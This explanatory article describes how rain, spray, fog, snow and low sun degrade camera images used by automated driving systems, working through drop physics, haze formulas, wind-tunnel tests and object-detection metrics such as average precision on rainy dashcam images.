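# Rain and adverse weather as a source of failures for camera-based automated driving

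## Camera-based driving and the problem of rain

Camera-based automated driving uses software to control a car, partly or fully, by working out from video images where the road runs and what is on it. Carmakers sell it as an aid to human drivers, and a few companies use it to run driverless taxis. A camera can detect things a driver needs to see that radar cannot detect, such as lane paint or the colour of a traffic light. Its main weakness, like that of the human eye, is that it needs a clear view. Rain puts water in the air in front of the camera and often on the glass, and it also wets the road, so the car takes longer to stop.

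Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Impact of Rain on Camera-Based Perception*, list object detection, classification, avoidance and path planning among the tasks that automated vehicles use cameras for. A bad image can therefore disrupt several tasks at once. Extreme weather is also a material risk for companies that run robotaxis (driverless taxis), according to Leggett (2026) in *Robotaxis must improve sensor infrastructure to weather climate risk*.

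### From the image to the brakes

Most descriptions of a camera-based driving system start with a pipeline, a series of programs that each process the output of the one before.

A camera's lens focuses light onto a chip, which records a grid of brightness and colour values many times a second. Cars carry several cameras, typically with the forward-facing ones behind the windshield and others in the bodywork. Each pixel's position shows the direction the light came from but not the distance, so the software has to infer distance. It can use the apparent size of a familiar object, the point where wheels or feet meet the road, the way the picture changes as the car moves, or the difference between two cameras' views. To use any of these cues, the software must locate details precisely in the picture.

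The system then detects objects with a neural network, which engineers have trained on a large number of images in which people marked the objects. For each new frame, the network outputs possible objects, each with a position, a type and a confidence score. The system discards those that score below a cut-off chosen by the designers. Raising the cut-off makes the system miss a larger share of real objects (its miss rate), while lowering it makes the system react more often to things that are not there. If rain smears a pedestrian's outline, the network may still detect the pedestrian but with a lower score, and whether the car reacts then depends on the cut-off.

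A single frame shows where things are but almost nothing about how they move. Tracking software therefore links detections of the same object across successive frames and estimates the object's speed and heading. It also bridges short gaps, so that one bad frame does not make it lose track of a car ahead. Tracking adds some delay because many trackers require several matching detections before they treat a new object as real. The delay is longer when the object flickers in and out of detection.

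A planner uses the tracks to predict where other road users will go over the next few seconds, then picks a path and a speed. A controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide to new United Nations rules on automated driving, divides the work similarly into perception, decision-making, planning and vehicle control. The planner's room to react depends on the detection distance, which is the distance at which the system first detects an object reliably enough to act on it.

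An end-to-end model joins these steps in one neural network. It takes in images, usually along with the car's speed and intended route, and outputs a path or a steering and braking command. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving, from which it learns what to extract from the images. Its appeal is that no hand-designed interface discards information between steps, so a faint shape that a separate detector would have rejected for its low score can still influence the path.

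Failures in rain are harder to trace in a single end-to-end network than in a pipeline. A tester can count the pedestrians that a pipeline's detector missed, but may see only that a car driven by an end-to-end model braked late, unless the developers also have the network output the objects it detects, as some do. Combining the steps in one network also does not recover what the camera failed to record, and a network trained on recordings can learn about rain only from the examples they contain.

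### Who watches the road, and with which sensors

The same software can be used for driver assistance, where a human driver must supervise it at all times, or for driverless operation, where no human is responsible for watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry standard, defines six finer levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request, whereas a Level 4 or 5 system must handle its own failures, stopping the car safely if necessary.

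SAE International assigns these levels by the role the designers intended for the human, regardless of what the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. The levels exclude automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only briefly and does not drive continuously. However, it often relies on the same kind of camera and detector as automated driving, so tests of emergency braking in rain are relevant to both.

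In the rain, there is a large difference between having a supervising driver and having none. A supervising driver who is attentive and can see better than the cameras can brake for a pedestrian they missed, but a driverless car has no driver to do this.

Driving systems also differ in their sensors. A camera-only system uses no radar or lidar. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser pulses, and both measure distance directly from the returning signal. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-known camera-only system. Despite its name, the version sold to owners is driver assistance. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes FSD as a system that "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras", in a passage quoted in CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla also used radar until it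 began to drop it in mid-2021, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept radar and lidar alongside its cameras. Whether cameras alone are enough remains disputed.

Neither kind of system has to work everywhere. Each is designed for a set of conditions called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples. A manufacturer could exclude snow, or rain above a certain intensity. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the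 weather and lighting in which their system is meant to operate, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to AUTOCRYPT's summary of the rules, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its domain. Safety in rain therefore depends a good deal on where the manufacturer sets the limit for rain, and on whether the car can detect that the limit has been exceeded.

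### Measuring rain and measuring danger

Rain rate is the depth of rain that falls per hour, in millimetres per hour (mm/h). One millimetre of rain is one litre of water per square metre. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the American Meteorological Society both name ranges of rain rate, but their scales differ at the higher rates. The WMO scale comes from *Observation of Present and Past Weather; State of the Ground*, a chapter in its measurement guide, and the Society's comes from its glossary entry *rain*.

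| Band | WMO (mm/h) | American Meteorological Society (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Light ("slight" in the WMO scale) | below 2.5 | up to 2.5 |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 10 | 2.6 to 7.6 |
| Heavy | 10 to 50 | above 7.6 |
| Violent | above 50 | no separate band |

Rain at 8 mm/h is therefore moderate on one scale and heavy on the other. If a test is described as taking place in "heavy rain" and no rate is given, the conditions could have been anything from steady rain to a cloudburst.

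The measurement period also matters, because a camera has to cope with the rate at each moment, which a daily total hides. WMO bases its bands on three minutes of rain, while news reports tend to give daily totals. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that the airport at San Antonio, Texas, recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain on one Monday in April 2026. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 4.7 mm/h, a moderate rate on either scale, yet Waymo described "a period of intense rain" that day.

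Even an exact rain rate is only a rough guide to how far one can see. The American Meteorological Society notes that drizzle, with drops generally under 0.5 mm across, reduces visibility much more than light rain does because its drops are much more numerous. Meteorologists define fog by visibility, generally under 1 km, not by rate of fall. For snow, WMO uses the depth of the melted water and counts anything above 5 mm/h as heavy. Results from fog or snow therefore do not fit naturally on the scale for rain.

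On the side of danger, the most common measure is time to collision, the gap to an object divided by the closing speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 30 ÷ 10 = 3 seconds. This assumes that both cars keep their present speed, and it doesn't apply when the gap is constant or growing. It also ignores the state of the road, although three seconds leaves less margin on wet asphalt than on dry because the same car brakes less sharply.

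A near-collision is an event in which road users narrowly avoid a crash. Researchers usually identify one by a low time to collision, hard braking or swerving. They choose their own thresholds, so counts from two studies are comparable only if the thresholds match. Near-collisions are useful because crashes are rare, but how well they track crashes needs to be checked in each case.

### How rain turns into a crash

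Raindrops in the air, adherent drops (those on the lens or the windshield in front of it) and spray from other cars' tyres all degrade the image. The detector then finds an object later, when it is closer and larger in the picture, or misses it. The planner cannot respond to an object until the detector reports it, so the car brakes later, and its tyres have less grip on the wet road. The system may also fail to register that its image is degraded, in which case it neither slows down nor warns anyone. A car that has already slowed for the weather can still stop in time after a late detection.

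### How developers have described it

Developers have known about most of this for a long time. In *Sensing in the rain. The limits of self-driving in sunny California* (2016), Waymo compared its cameras and lasers to human drivers, who see less in the rain. Its engineers had built a kind of windscreen wiper for the sensor dome on the roof. The lasers detected raindrops, so the software had to filter them out, but they did not cause problems for radar. The cars could estimate how severe the rain was and drove more cautiously on slippery roads. In a bad storm they pulled over and waited, and test drivers were on board to take over. Waymo had also begun collecting data in rain and snow.

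By 2019 Waymo had a commercial service in Phoenix and had tested in 25 cities, including rainy Miami and Kirkland, Washington. Waymo argued in a post that year that human drivers depend mainly on their eyes, whereas its cars could also use radar and lidar when the camera's view was impaired. It said the cars would still come to a safe stop if the weather became too bad. The company also cited a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of crashes in the United States each year. That share is not a crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the distance or time people drive in such weather.

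Both posts are a company's account of its own product. They are good evidence of what engineers worried about and tried, but neither contains a rain rate, a detection distance or a count of failures. In both years, the engineers dealt with poor camera images mostly by relying on other sensors, which a camera-only system does not have. The approach has lasted. Gordon (2026), in *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?*, lists custom wipers, imaging radar and live weather maps used to steer cars away from flash floods among Waymo's current measures.

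Waymo's driverless cars now operate in rain, though with interruptions. The company paused service in San Antonio in April 2026 after the incident that KSAT reported, and in six US cities the following month after cars drove onto flooded roads (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). The evidence that Tesla's camera-only Robotaxi service in Austin operates in rain is indirect. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* attributes the service's 11 p.m. closing time to animals that are hard to see in the dark, not to weather, which suggests but does not confirm that the cars drive in rain. FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system, also warns of poor visibility, so the company evidently expects owners to encounter such conditions while using it, but the warning does not show how much rain the system can handle.

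## How rain, fog and snow change the camera image

Rain alters a camera image at several points between the scene and the software. In a 2023 review, Brophy and colleagues proposed an Image Formation Framework to sort these effects. They modelled it on a communications link, in which a sender puts a message into a channel, the channel adds noise, and a receiver has to work out the message from what arrives. In the framework, light from an object passes through a channel to a sensor, and software then processes the recorded data. An engineer can examine what the rain has changed at each stage.

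*Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (Brophy, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain of effects. Rain changes how pedestrians look, because they put up umbrellas or hoods, and how they behave. Falling drops bend and reflect light on its way to the camera, and drops on the lens distort the view or block parts of it. The image sensor records all these effects together, so a pale smudge in a single frame could come from distant rain, spray behind a truck or a drop on the glass, and a wiper can remove only the drop.

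The framework sorts the effects but does not give their size. For that one needs the physics of drops.

### Falling drops and streaks

How a raindrop looks to a camera depends mainly on its diameter and speed. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) collects most of the formulas used here for a program that adds rain to 3D reconstructions of real streets, so that developers can test driving software in them.

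Rain always contains a mixture of drop sizes. Garg and Nayar, in *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, used a long-established empirical rule for the mixture, the Marshall–Palmer distribution. If D is the drop's diameter in millimetres and R is the rain rate in mm/h, the number of drops of that size in a cubic metre of air is proportional to

exp(−4.1 · R^−0.21 · D)

where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Small drops greatly outnumber large ones at any rain rate, but the imbalance shrinks as the rain gets heavier. By this formula, about 0.3% of drops are more than 2 mm across at 5 mm/h, and about 1.8% at 30 mm/h.

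Wang and colleagues instead fitted a gamma distribution to measured rain. It gives the probability density of each diameter as

p(D) = D^(μ−1) · exp(−D/θ) / (Γ(μ) · θ^μ)

The shape parameter μ and the scale parameter θ (in millimetres) both depend on the rain rate. The gamma function, Γ(μ), makes the probabilities add up to one. The average diameter is μ · θ. When μ is above 1, the curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and tails off, whereas the Marshall–Palmer curve is highest for the smallest drops. A rain simulator can draw random diameters from whichever distribution its designers chose, as the simulator in *Learning from Rendering* (2025) does. GSRAIN covers only 0 to 13 mm/h, so its calibration stops near the bottom of WMO's "heavy" band.

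A falling drop soon reaches a steady speed at which air resistance balances its weight. For that speed, V, in metres per second, Wang and colleagues fitted

V = −0.342 · D² + 3.379 · D + 0.340

with D again in millimetres. A 1 mm drop falls at about 3.4 m/s, a 2 mm drop at 5.7 m/s and a 4 mm drop at 8.4 m/s. The formula should not be used much beyond that, because the curve peaks at about 5 mm and then turns down. An older rule, quoted in *Removing rain streaks by a linear model* (2018), is V = 200 · √a, with the radius a in metres. It gives 6.3 m/s for the 2 mm drop, roughly a tenth more, which is a fair indication of how far to trust the streak lengths below.

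Garg and Nayar showed that raindrops, though transparent, are visible because each one works like a wide-angle lens, gathering light from a large part of the surroundings and sending it towards the camera. They checked the geometry by photographing a checkerboard through an acrylic ball, and their model predicted the positions of the squares' corners to within 1% of the ball's diameter. They also filmed drops falling in front of stripes of different greys under an overcast sky. A drop's average brightness did not depend strongly on the stripe behind it, because the stripe filled only a small part of the drop's field of view. By day, much of the rest of that view is sky, so drops usually look brighter than a road or a dark car behind them.

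The camera does not normally catch the drop as a dot. While the shutter is open the drop keeps falling, and it leaves a streak whose length is the fall speed multiplied by the exposure time T:

L = V · T

At any point along the streak, the drop is in front of the background for only part of the exposure. That part is the time the drop takes to fall through its own diameter, divided by the exposure time:

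α = D / (V · T)

Here α is the opacity, the share of the pixel's exposure that the drop takes up. The pixel records a mixture of (1 − α) parts background and α parts drop.

A 2 mm raindrop falls past a stationary camera at about 5.7 m/s. During an exposure of 5 milliseconds (ms), it falls 5.7 × 0.005 = 0.029 m and leaves a streak 29 mm long. The streak's opacity is the drop's diameter divided by the streak's length, 2 ÷ 29, or about 7%. With an exposure of 1 ms, the streak is about 6 mm long and its opacity is about 35%. If the drop is twice as bright as the background, the pixel is 7% too bright in the first case and 35% too bright in the second. Below about 0.35 ms, the formula gives an opacity above 100% because the drop moves less than its own diameter during the exposure, so the image shows a drop instead of a streak.

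Rain streaks therefore become longer and fainter as exposure time increases. Cameras lengthen the exposure in poor light, which helps to hide rain at dusk but also blurs moving objects. At night, headlights and street lamps can make drops much brighter than the dark background, so that even streaks with low opacity are visible.

### Distant drops and lost contrast

A camera can resolve only drops that are close to it. An object of width w at distance z covers f · w / z pixels, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. A drop of diameter D therefore covers exactly one pixel at the distance

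d = f · D

A 2 mm drop shrinks to one pixel at 2 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and at 4 m from a narrower-angle camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Beyond the one-pixel distance, Wang and colleagues model a drop's opacity as falling in inverse proportion to its distance, until individual drops merge into an even haze. The distance at which the haze begins depends on the brightness of the scene and the sensitivity of the camera.

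Almost all the raindrops in view are too far away to cover a full pixel. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder et al., 2020) simulated rain in front of the camera used to record KITTI, a set of driving images. Only 1.24% of drops covered a pixel or more at 50 mm/h, and 0.7% at 5 mm/h. At the higher rate, 98.7% of the drops that the simulation drew individually were within 4 m of the camera. Visible streaks therefore come mainly from rain just in front of the car, while a pedestrian 60 m away is behind many drops that the camera cannot resolve individually.

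Those drops weaken the light coming from the pedestrian. Tremblay and colleagues multiply the original image by

exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rain rate in mm/h and d is the distance to the object. They give no unit for d, but only kilometres produce sensible values. The loss is exponential because every metre of rainy air removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. The table gives the share of light that remains according to this formula.

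| Rain rate | At 50 m | At 100 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm/h | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 mm/h | 93% | 86% | 75% |
| 50 mm/h | 81% | 65% | 42% |

The difference in brightness between an object and its surroundings shrinks by the same factor. Rain also scatters daylight into the camera, and this added light increases as less of the object's own light reaches the camera. It brightens dark and bright areas alike, so distant objects look pale as well as faint. The relation between rain rate, distance and lost light is regular enough that Kanazawa and Uchida, in *Degradation of Commercially Available Digital Camera Images*, tried to use it to measure rainfall with ordinary outdoor cameras.

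By these figures, haze is a minor problem at city distances except in a downpour. Measurements in controlled rain showed much greater image degradation. *The Impact of Rain on Image Quality From Sensors* (2025), a study from the University of Galway and the supplier Valeo, reports that Weber contrast fell by up to 70% at 30 m in rain of 38 mm/h. (Weber contrast is the difference in brightness between a target and its background, divided by the background's brightness.) The signal-to-noise ratio fell by 45% at 40 m at the same rain rate, and colour error rose by 42%.

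For 30 m and 38 mm/h, the haze formula gives a loss of about 10%. Something else must have caused most of the 70% loss, unless the artificial rain differed greatly from the natural rain on which the formula is based. One possible cause is rain scattering light in front of a dark background, which can lower Weber contrast by much more than the formula predicts. Other possible causes are streaks close to the camera and water on the targets. The 70% is also a maximum, so it should not be taken as typical of rain at that rate.

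Controlled tests make it easier to isolate the effect of rain than road recordings do, because rain on a real road usually comes with darker skies and different traffic. For *On the impact of rain on computer vision in automotive applications*, Brophy (2025) collected data at a test centre in Roding, Germany, where he could compare the same scene with and without rain under otherwise constant conditions. However, a loss of image quality is weak evidence about detection, because conventional measures of image quality predict the performance of machine-learning models poorly, as Brophy and colleagues note in their 2025 paper.

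### Water on the glass

*Removing rain streaks by a linear model* gives 1.2 ms as the longest time a falling drop takes to pass a pixel. An adherent drop stays in place until a wiper, gravity or the airflow removes it, which may take many seconds. The tracking software described earlier can bridge one bad frame, but an adherent drop may spoil the same part of the picture in hundreds of consecutive frames.

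A 2 mm raindrop on glass 50 mm in front of the camera lens spans the same angle as a car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 45 m. Because the camera is focused far beyond the glass, the drop appears as a soft-edged patch. The drop bends the light passing through it, so the patch mixes light from other parts of the scene with whatever light still reaches the lens around the drop. Depending on the drop's thickness and position, the car behind it may look blurred or displaced, or may disappear.

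Water forms separate, strongly curved beads with clear gaps between them on glass that repels it. If the glass wets easily, the water spreads into flatter drops or a film, which may blur a larger area more gently.

The wipers usually sweep the part of the windshield in front of the main camera. Image quality varies with each stroke because drops build up between strokes, the blade briefly blocks part of the view as it crosses, and the glass is clearest just after it passes. A worn blade can leave a thin smear, and if the wipers move too slowly for the rain, drops cover the glass again before the blade returns.

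Side and rear cameras generally have no wiper. Water lands directly on the lens or its cover, where one drop can cover much more of the camera's view than it would on a windshield. The drop stays until it runs off, blows away or dries, unless the car has a cleaning device.

Spray adds water from below, in a mixture of drops and mist that is densest behind large vehicles and at high speed. The same volume of water blocks more light when the droplets are finer, because droplets a tenth as wide present ten times as much total area to the light. A small amount of water in fine mist can therefore hide the back of a truck that ordinary rain would barely dim.

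Spray depends on how much water lies on the road and on the vehicles driving through it, so the rain rate predicts it poorly. Spray can still be heavy after the rain has stopped. It also carries dirt, which may leave a film on a camera mounted low on the bodywork.

### Wet roads

A dry road is rough and scatters light in all directions, including back towards the car's camera. Water fills the hollows and makes the surface smoother, so it reflects more of the light like a mirror. At night, most of the light from the car's headlights therefore reflects forward, away from the camera, and the road looks black. Oncoming headlights, brake lights and shop signs also appear as long, bright reflections on the asphalt.

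Both changes affect lane markings. Road paint normally contains small glass beads that reflect headlight beams back to the driver, but a layer of water over the beads disrupts this reflection. In daylight, a strip of reflected sky can look as pale as the paint. A reflected lamp may also form a long thin line where the software searches for a lane marking.

These effects are hard to express in a simple formula because they depend on the surface, the depth of water and the position of every light. Tremblay and colleagues say their purely physical method leaves out wetness, reflections and clouds. A test that adds only streaks and haze to a dry picture may therefore understate the effect of rain. Recordings of a real wet road include the missing effects. For *Video Based Simulation of Daytime and Nighttime Rain Affecting Driver Visibility*, engineers filmed the driver's view at one location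 by day and by night, both in dry conditions and at varying rates of rain, and examined how the rain changed it.

Cameras in different places on the car face different combinations of these problems.

| Effect | Camera behind the windshield | Exposed side or rear camera |
|---|---|---|
| Falling drops | Streaks close to the car, haze over long distances | Streaks close to the car; less haze, since most objects of interest are nearer |
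| Adherent drops | On the windshield, until the next wiper stroke | On the lens or its cover, often for longer |
| Spray | Mainly from vehicles ahead and oncoming traffic | Also from the car's own tyres and vehicles alongside, with more dirt |
| Wipers | The blade briefly blocks the view and may leave a smear | Usually no wiper |
| Wet road | Reflected lights and faint lane markings ahead | Reflected lights and faint markings beside or behind the car |

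### What the car's own speed adds

The worked example above was for a stationary camera. A car at 100 km/h travels at 27.8 m/s, about five times the fall speed of a 2 mm drop, so from the car the rain seems to come almost horizontally.

For a side camera, the drops sweep across the picture. The car's motion and the drops' fall combine to give a relative speed of about 28.4 m/s, ignoring the air that the car drags along. In a 5 ms exposure, each drop then leaves a streak 142 mm long with an opacity of 1.4%, compared with 29 mm and 7% for the stationary camera. Increasing the exposure time fivefold would have about the same effect on each streak.

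A forward-facing camera on a moving car moves into the rain, so the streaks in its image spread from the point towards which the car is travelling. Drops straight ahead hardly move across the picture, while those off to the side move outwards quickly. *A Survey on Rain Removal from Video and Single Image* (2019) describes streaks within one frame as running in almost the same direction. This assumption is common in rain removal and is reasonable for a fixed camera, but not for one moving fast through the rain.

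Speed also puts more water on the glass. *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances* (Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab, 2022) distinguishes the perceived intensity of rain, which is the rate a moving surface experiences, from the natural rate a roadside gauge would record. It puts the ratio of perceived to natural intensity at 1.4 for a car travelling at 50 km/h, 4.0 at 75 km/h and 10.0 at 100 km/h. The ratio rises about sevenfold between 50 and 100 km/h, but a simple count of the drops an upright surface sweeps up would only double, so the ratios are best treated as settings of this one experiment.

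Pao and colleagues sprayed water into a small wind tunnel, whose test section was 0.4 m high and 0.5 m wide, and let the wind carry it onto a camera and a lidar side by side. They combined three categories of rain with three driving speeds, for nine conditions in all. A laser instrument measured the rain, with these results for perceived intensity and average drop size:

| Rain category | 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 100 km/h |
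|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5.7 mm/h, 0.67 mm | 15.2 mm/h, 0.78 mm | 33.5 mm/h, 0.79 mm |
| Moderate | 17.4 mm/h, 0.68 mm | 33.1 mm/h, 0.79 mm | 106.5 mm/h, 1.17 mm |
| Heavy | 32.7 mm/h, 0.79 mm | 107.6 mm/h, 1.18 mm | 194.4 mm/h, 1.46 mm |

Each condition ran for two minutes once wind and rain had settled. The camera recorded 640 by 480 pixels over a 140° field of view. The lidar measured the distance to a single point up to 8 m away, 100 times a second. Both sensors were behind an uncoated acrylic sheet 1 mm thick, on which water tended to spread. The researchers judged the camera by dividing each image into 63 boxes and having a neural network, originally developed for microscope images, rate whether each box was in focus. They judged the lidar by how often and how far its readings strayed from the true distance.

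The camera did best in light rain at 50 km/h, where most boxes stayed in focus, and worst in heavy rain at 100 km/h, where only small areas stayed in focus. The lidar also got worse as the perceived rain increased. Some of its readings fell to zero, and Pao and colleagues suspect that in those cases a large drop reflected the whole pulse straight back.

The design also allows a comparison of speeds at equal perceived rain. Heavy rain at 50 km/h, moderate rain at 75 km/h and light rain at 100 km/h all produced about 33 mm/h of perceived rain with drops averaging 0.79 mm, so only the wind differed appreciably. The lidar improved as speed rose, because the faster air pushed drops across its narrow 2° beam more quickly and the signal recovered sooner. The abstract describes this as an improvement in "perception", but the camera's focus got worse with speed in this comparison too. Pao and colleagues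 suggest that the camera's view is so wide that a drop moving across the sheet shifts only slightly relative to it and keeps degrading the image. They attribute the camera's decline mainly to greater perceived rain, which can explain the results within one rain category but not the decline at equal perceived rain.

In real weather, the natural rain rate doesn't depend on a car's speed, so a faster car meets more water, and these results don't mean that a driver should speed up to clear the sensors. In the experiment, going from 50 to 100 km/h in light rain raised the perceived rate from 5.7 to 33.5 mm/h. The drops hit the sheet at only 25 to 32 km/h, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation because a car at motorway speed would strike them much harder. The test also used no wiper and measured focus without checking whether software could still find a pedestrian. The results give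 good reason to expect that driving faster in a given rain worsens a camera's view, but the size of the effect on an actual car could be quite different.

### Fog, snow and low sun

Fog droplets are far smaller than raindrops. Garg and Nayar give a range of 1 to 10 micrometres for fog and 1 to 10 mm for rain. A 10-micrometre droplet has 1/200 the diameter of a 2 mm raindrop, so the same volume of water presents 200 times the area. No camera can pick out individual fog droplets, and each pixel averages over a huge number of them. Fog therefore reduces contrast smoothly and steadily, without streaks, whereas the effect of rain changes from frame to frame. Garg and Nayar call fog steady weather and rain dynamic weather.

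The haze formula lets us compare rain and fog by visibility, which one standard definition gives as the distance over which air removes 95% of the light in a beam. For rain at 50 mm/h, the formula gives a visibility of about 700 m, comparable to thin fog. Fog with a visibility of 100 m removes light seven times as fast per metre, so a system that works in the haze of heavy rain could still fail in such fog. Tests in fog also don't show whether a system works with raindrops on its lens.

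Snowflakes are large enough for a camera to see individually, but they do not act as small lenses. Rousseau (2005), in *Realistic real time rain rendering*, notes that computer graphics can treat falling snow as opaque and diffuse, so it hides what is behind it and scatters light evenly. Flakes also fall slowly. A flake 5 mm across that falls at 1 m/s moves 5 mm during a 5 ms exposure, so the streak formula gives an opacity of 100%, compared with 7% for the raindrop. Wind blows flakes about more than raindrops, and flakes follow less regular paths. Snow on the ground can bury lane markings completely, and snow on an exposed camera can build up or freeze into an opaque layer.

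Low sun degrades the image even in clear air. Direct sunlight saturates the pixels it falls on, and reflections between the lens elements spread some of it across the rest of the image as flare. Shortening the exposure protects the bright areas but leaves shaded ones too dark. Drops or dirt on the glass scatter the sunlight further, and a wet road can reflect more glare from below, so conditions are especially difficult when the sun comes out just after a shower. Unlike haze, glare depends on direction, so it can blind a front camera while a rear camera on the same car has a clear view.

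## How detection of vehicles, people and lanes declines in rain

Measures of image quality are a poor guide to how well vision software performs. Brophy and colleagues describe an older experiment in which rain removed 48% of the distinctive points that one standard method finds in an image and 67% of those that another finds, yet software could still stitch the images together almost as well as before. Researchers therefore have to measure rain's effect on detection directly, by running detectors on rainy images and counting the mistakes.

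### From pixels to scored boxes

Most detectors in recent rain studies were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people drew a box around each object and named it. COCO contains few rainy pictures, so the training scenes were mostly dry.

The network first turns the pixels of a new image into features, which are numbers that represent edges, textures and larger shapes. It then uses the features to compute many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors do both in a single pass, which is faster but usually a little less accurate. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to relate the objects in a scene to one another.

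A detector often predicts several boxes for the same car. Most detectors keep the highest-scoring box and delete any others that overlap it heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression. Rain lowers the scores of correct boxes. It may also shift the boxes, because smeared edges are harder to locate.

### Precision, recall and average precision

To grade a detector, a test program compares its boxes with boxes that people have drawn on the same images. The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU):

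IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU with a real object's box is at least 0.5. Two ratios then describe the detector at a given confidence cut-off:

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the detector outputs

recall = real objects found ÷ all real objects

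The miss rate is 1 minus the recall. Precision and recall both change with the cut-off, so average precision (AP) combines the results for all cut-offs.

Suppose an image shows four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score. For each box, it gives the precision and recall the detector would have if it kept only that box and the ones above it.

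| Score | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each pedestrian the detector finds adds a quarter to the recall, weighted by the precision at that point, and the pedestrian it never finds adds nothing:

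AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.69

AP50 is the average precision when a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. AP50:95 is the mean of the average precision at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so detectors that place their boxes more accurately score higher.

### What average precision can hide

Average precision gives every object the same weight, and most objects in a typical set of images are fairly close to the camera. In a hypothetical test with 100 pedestrians, 90 are within 40 m and 10 are farther away. If the detector outputs no false boxes, precision is always 1 and average precision equals recall.

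| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Found within 40 m | 86 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Found beyond 40 m | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average precision | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Average precision falls by only 0.06, but the miss rate for distant pedestrians, whom a fast-moving car most needs to detect early, rises from 20% to 80%.

Many studies also give separate results for small, medium and large objects, but these are of limited use because the small category spans a wide range of distances. "Small" usually means covering less than 32 × 32 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide is small beyond about 29 m, so the category includes people at both 30 m and 100 m.

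AP50 can also hide errors in distance. If such a camera is 1.4 m above a flat road, the wheels of a car 50 m away appear 28 pixels below the horizon. If rain hides the bottom of the car and the detector draws its box 5 pixels too short, software that infers distance from where the wheels meet the road would place the car at 61 m. A car 1.5 m high is 30 pixels tall at 50 m, so the short box still has an IoU of 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83, and counts as correct under AP50.

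### Dashcam images labelled as rainy

The largest recent comparison on ordinary roads found almost no loss in detection in rain. Brophy's team, from the universities of Galway and Limerick and the supplier Valeo, used BDD100K, a public set of 100,000 dashboard-camera images. They compared 2,903 daytime images labelled rainy with 27,365 labelled clear, overcast or cloudy. They excluded night images because a camera cannot keep image brightness constant in low light, which would have made it hard to separate the effect of rain from that of darkness.

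Brophy and colleagues ran seven detectors on these images: four sizes of YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, DETR and RTMDet. All were trained on COCO and not retrained on driving images. Faster R-CNN performed best, and its AP50 fell from 0.39 without rain to 0.38 with it. The AP50 of the medium YOLOv8 rose slightly, from 0.311 to 0.313.

The results varied more with object size. For small objects, AP50:95 fell by 0.003 in rain. Scores for medium objects generally rose, with the largest YOLOv8 model going from 0.264 to 0.272. Scores for large objects fell the most, and RTMDet had the biggest drop, from 0.512 to 0.448. The researchers suggest that water may be more likely to block part of a large object because it fills more of the image.

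In rain, the share of missed objects fell for all seven detectors, and they confused one type of object with another less often. All except DETR placed boxes less accurately. Average recall still fell by about 1%, perhaps because it also requires tightly placed boxes.

The team also measured the pixels of the objects and their backgrounds, using images on which people had traced exact outlines. Colour saturation fell by 20% for objects and 26% for backgrounds. Pixel variance, a rough measure of noise and texture, fell by 12% for objects and 14% for backgrounds. Objects became about 5% brighter. The backgrounds lost detail, as measured by Shannon entropy, but the objects did not. Brophy and colleagues suggest that a plainer background can make a medium-sized object easier to pick out, but they call this speculative.

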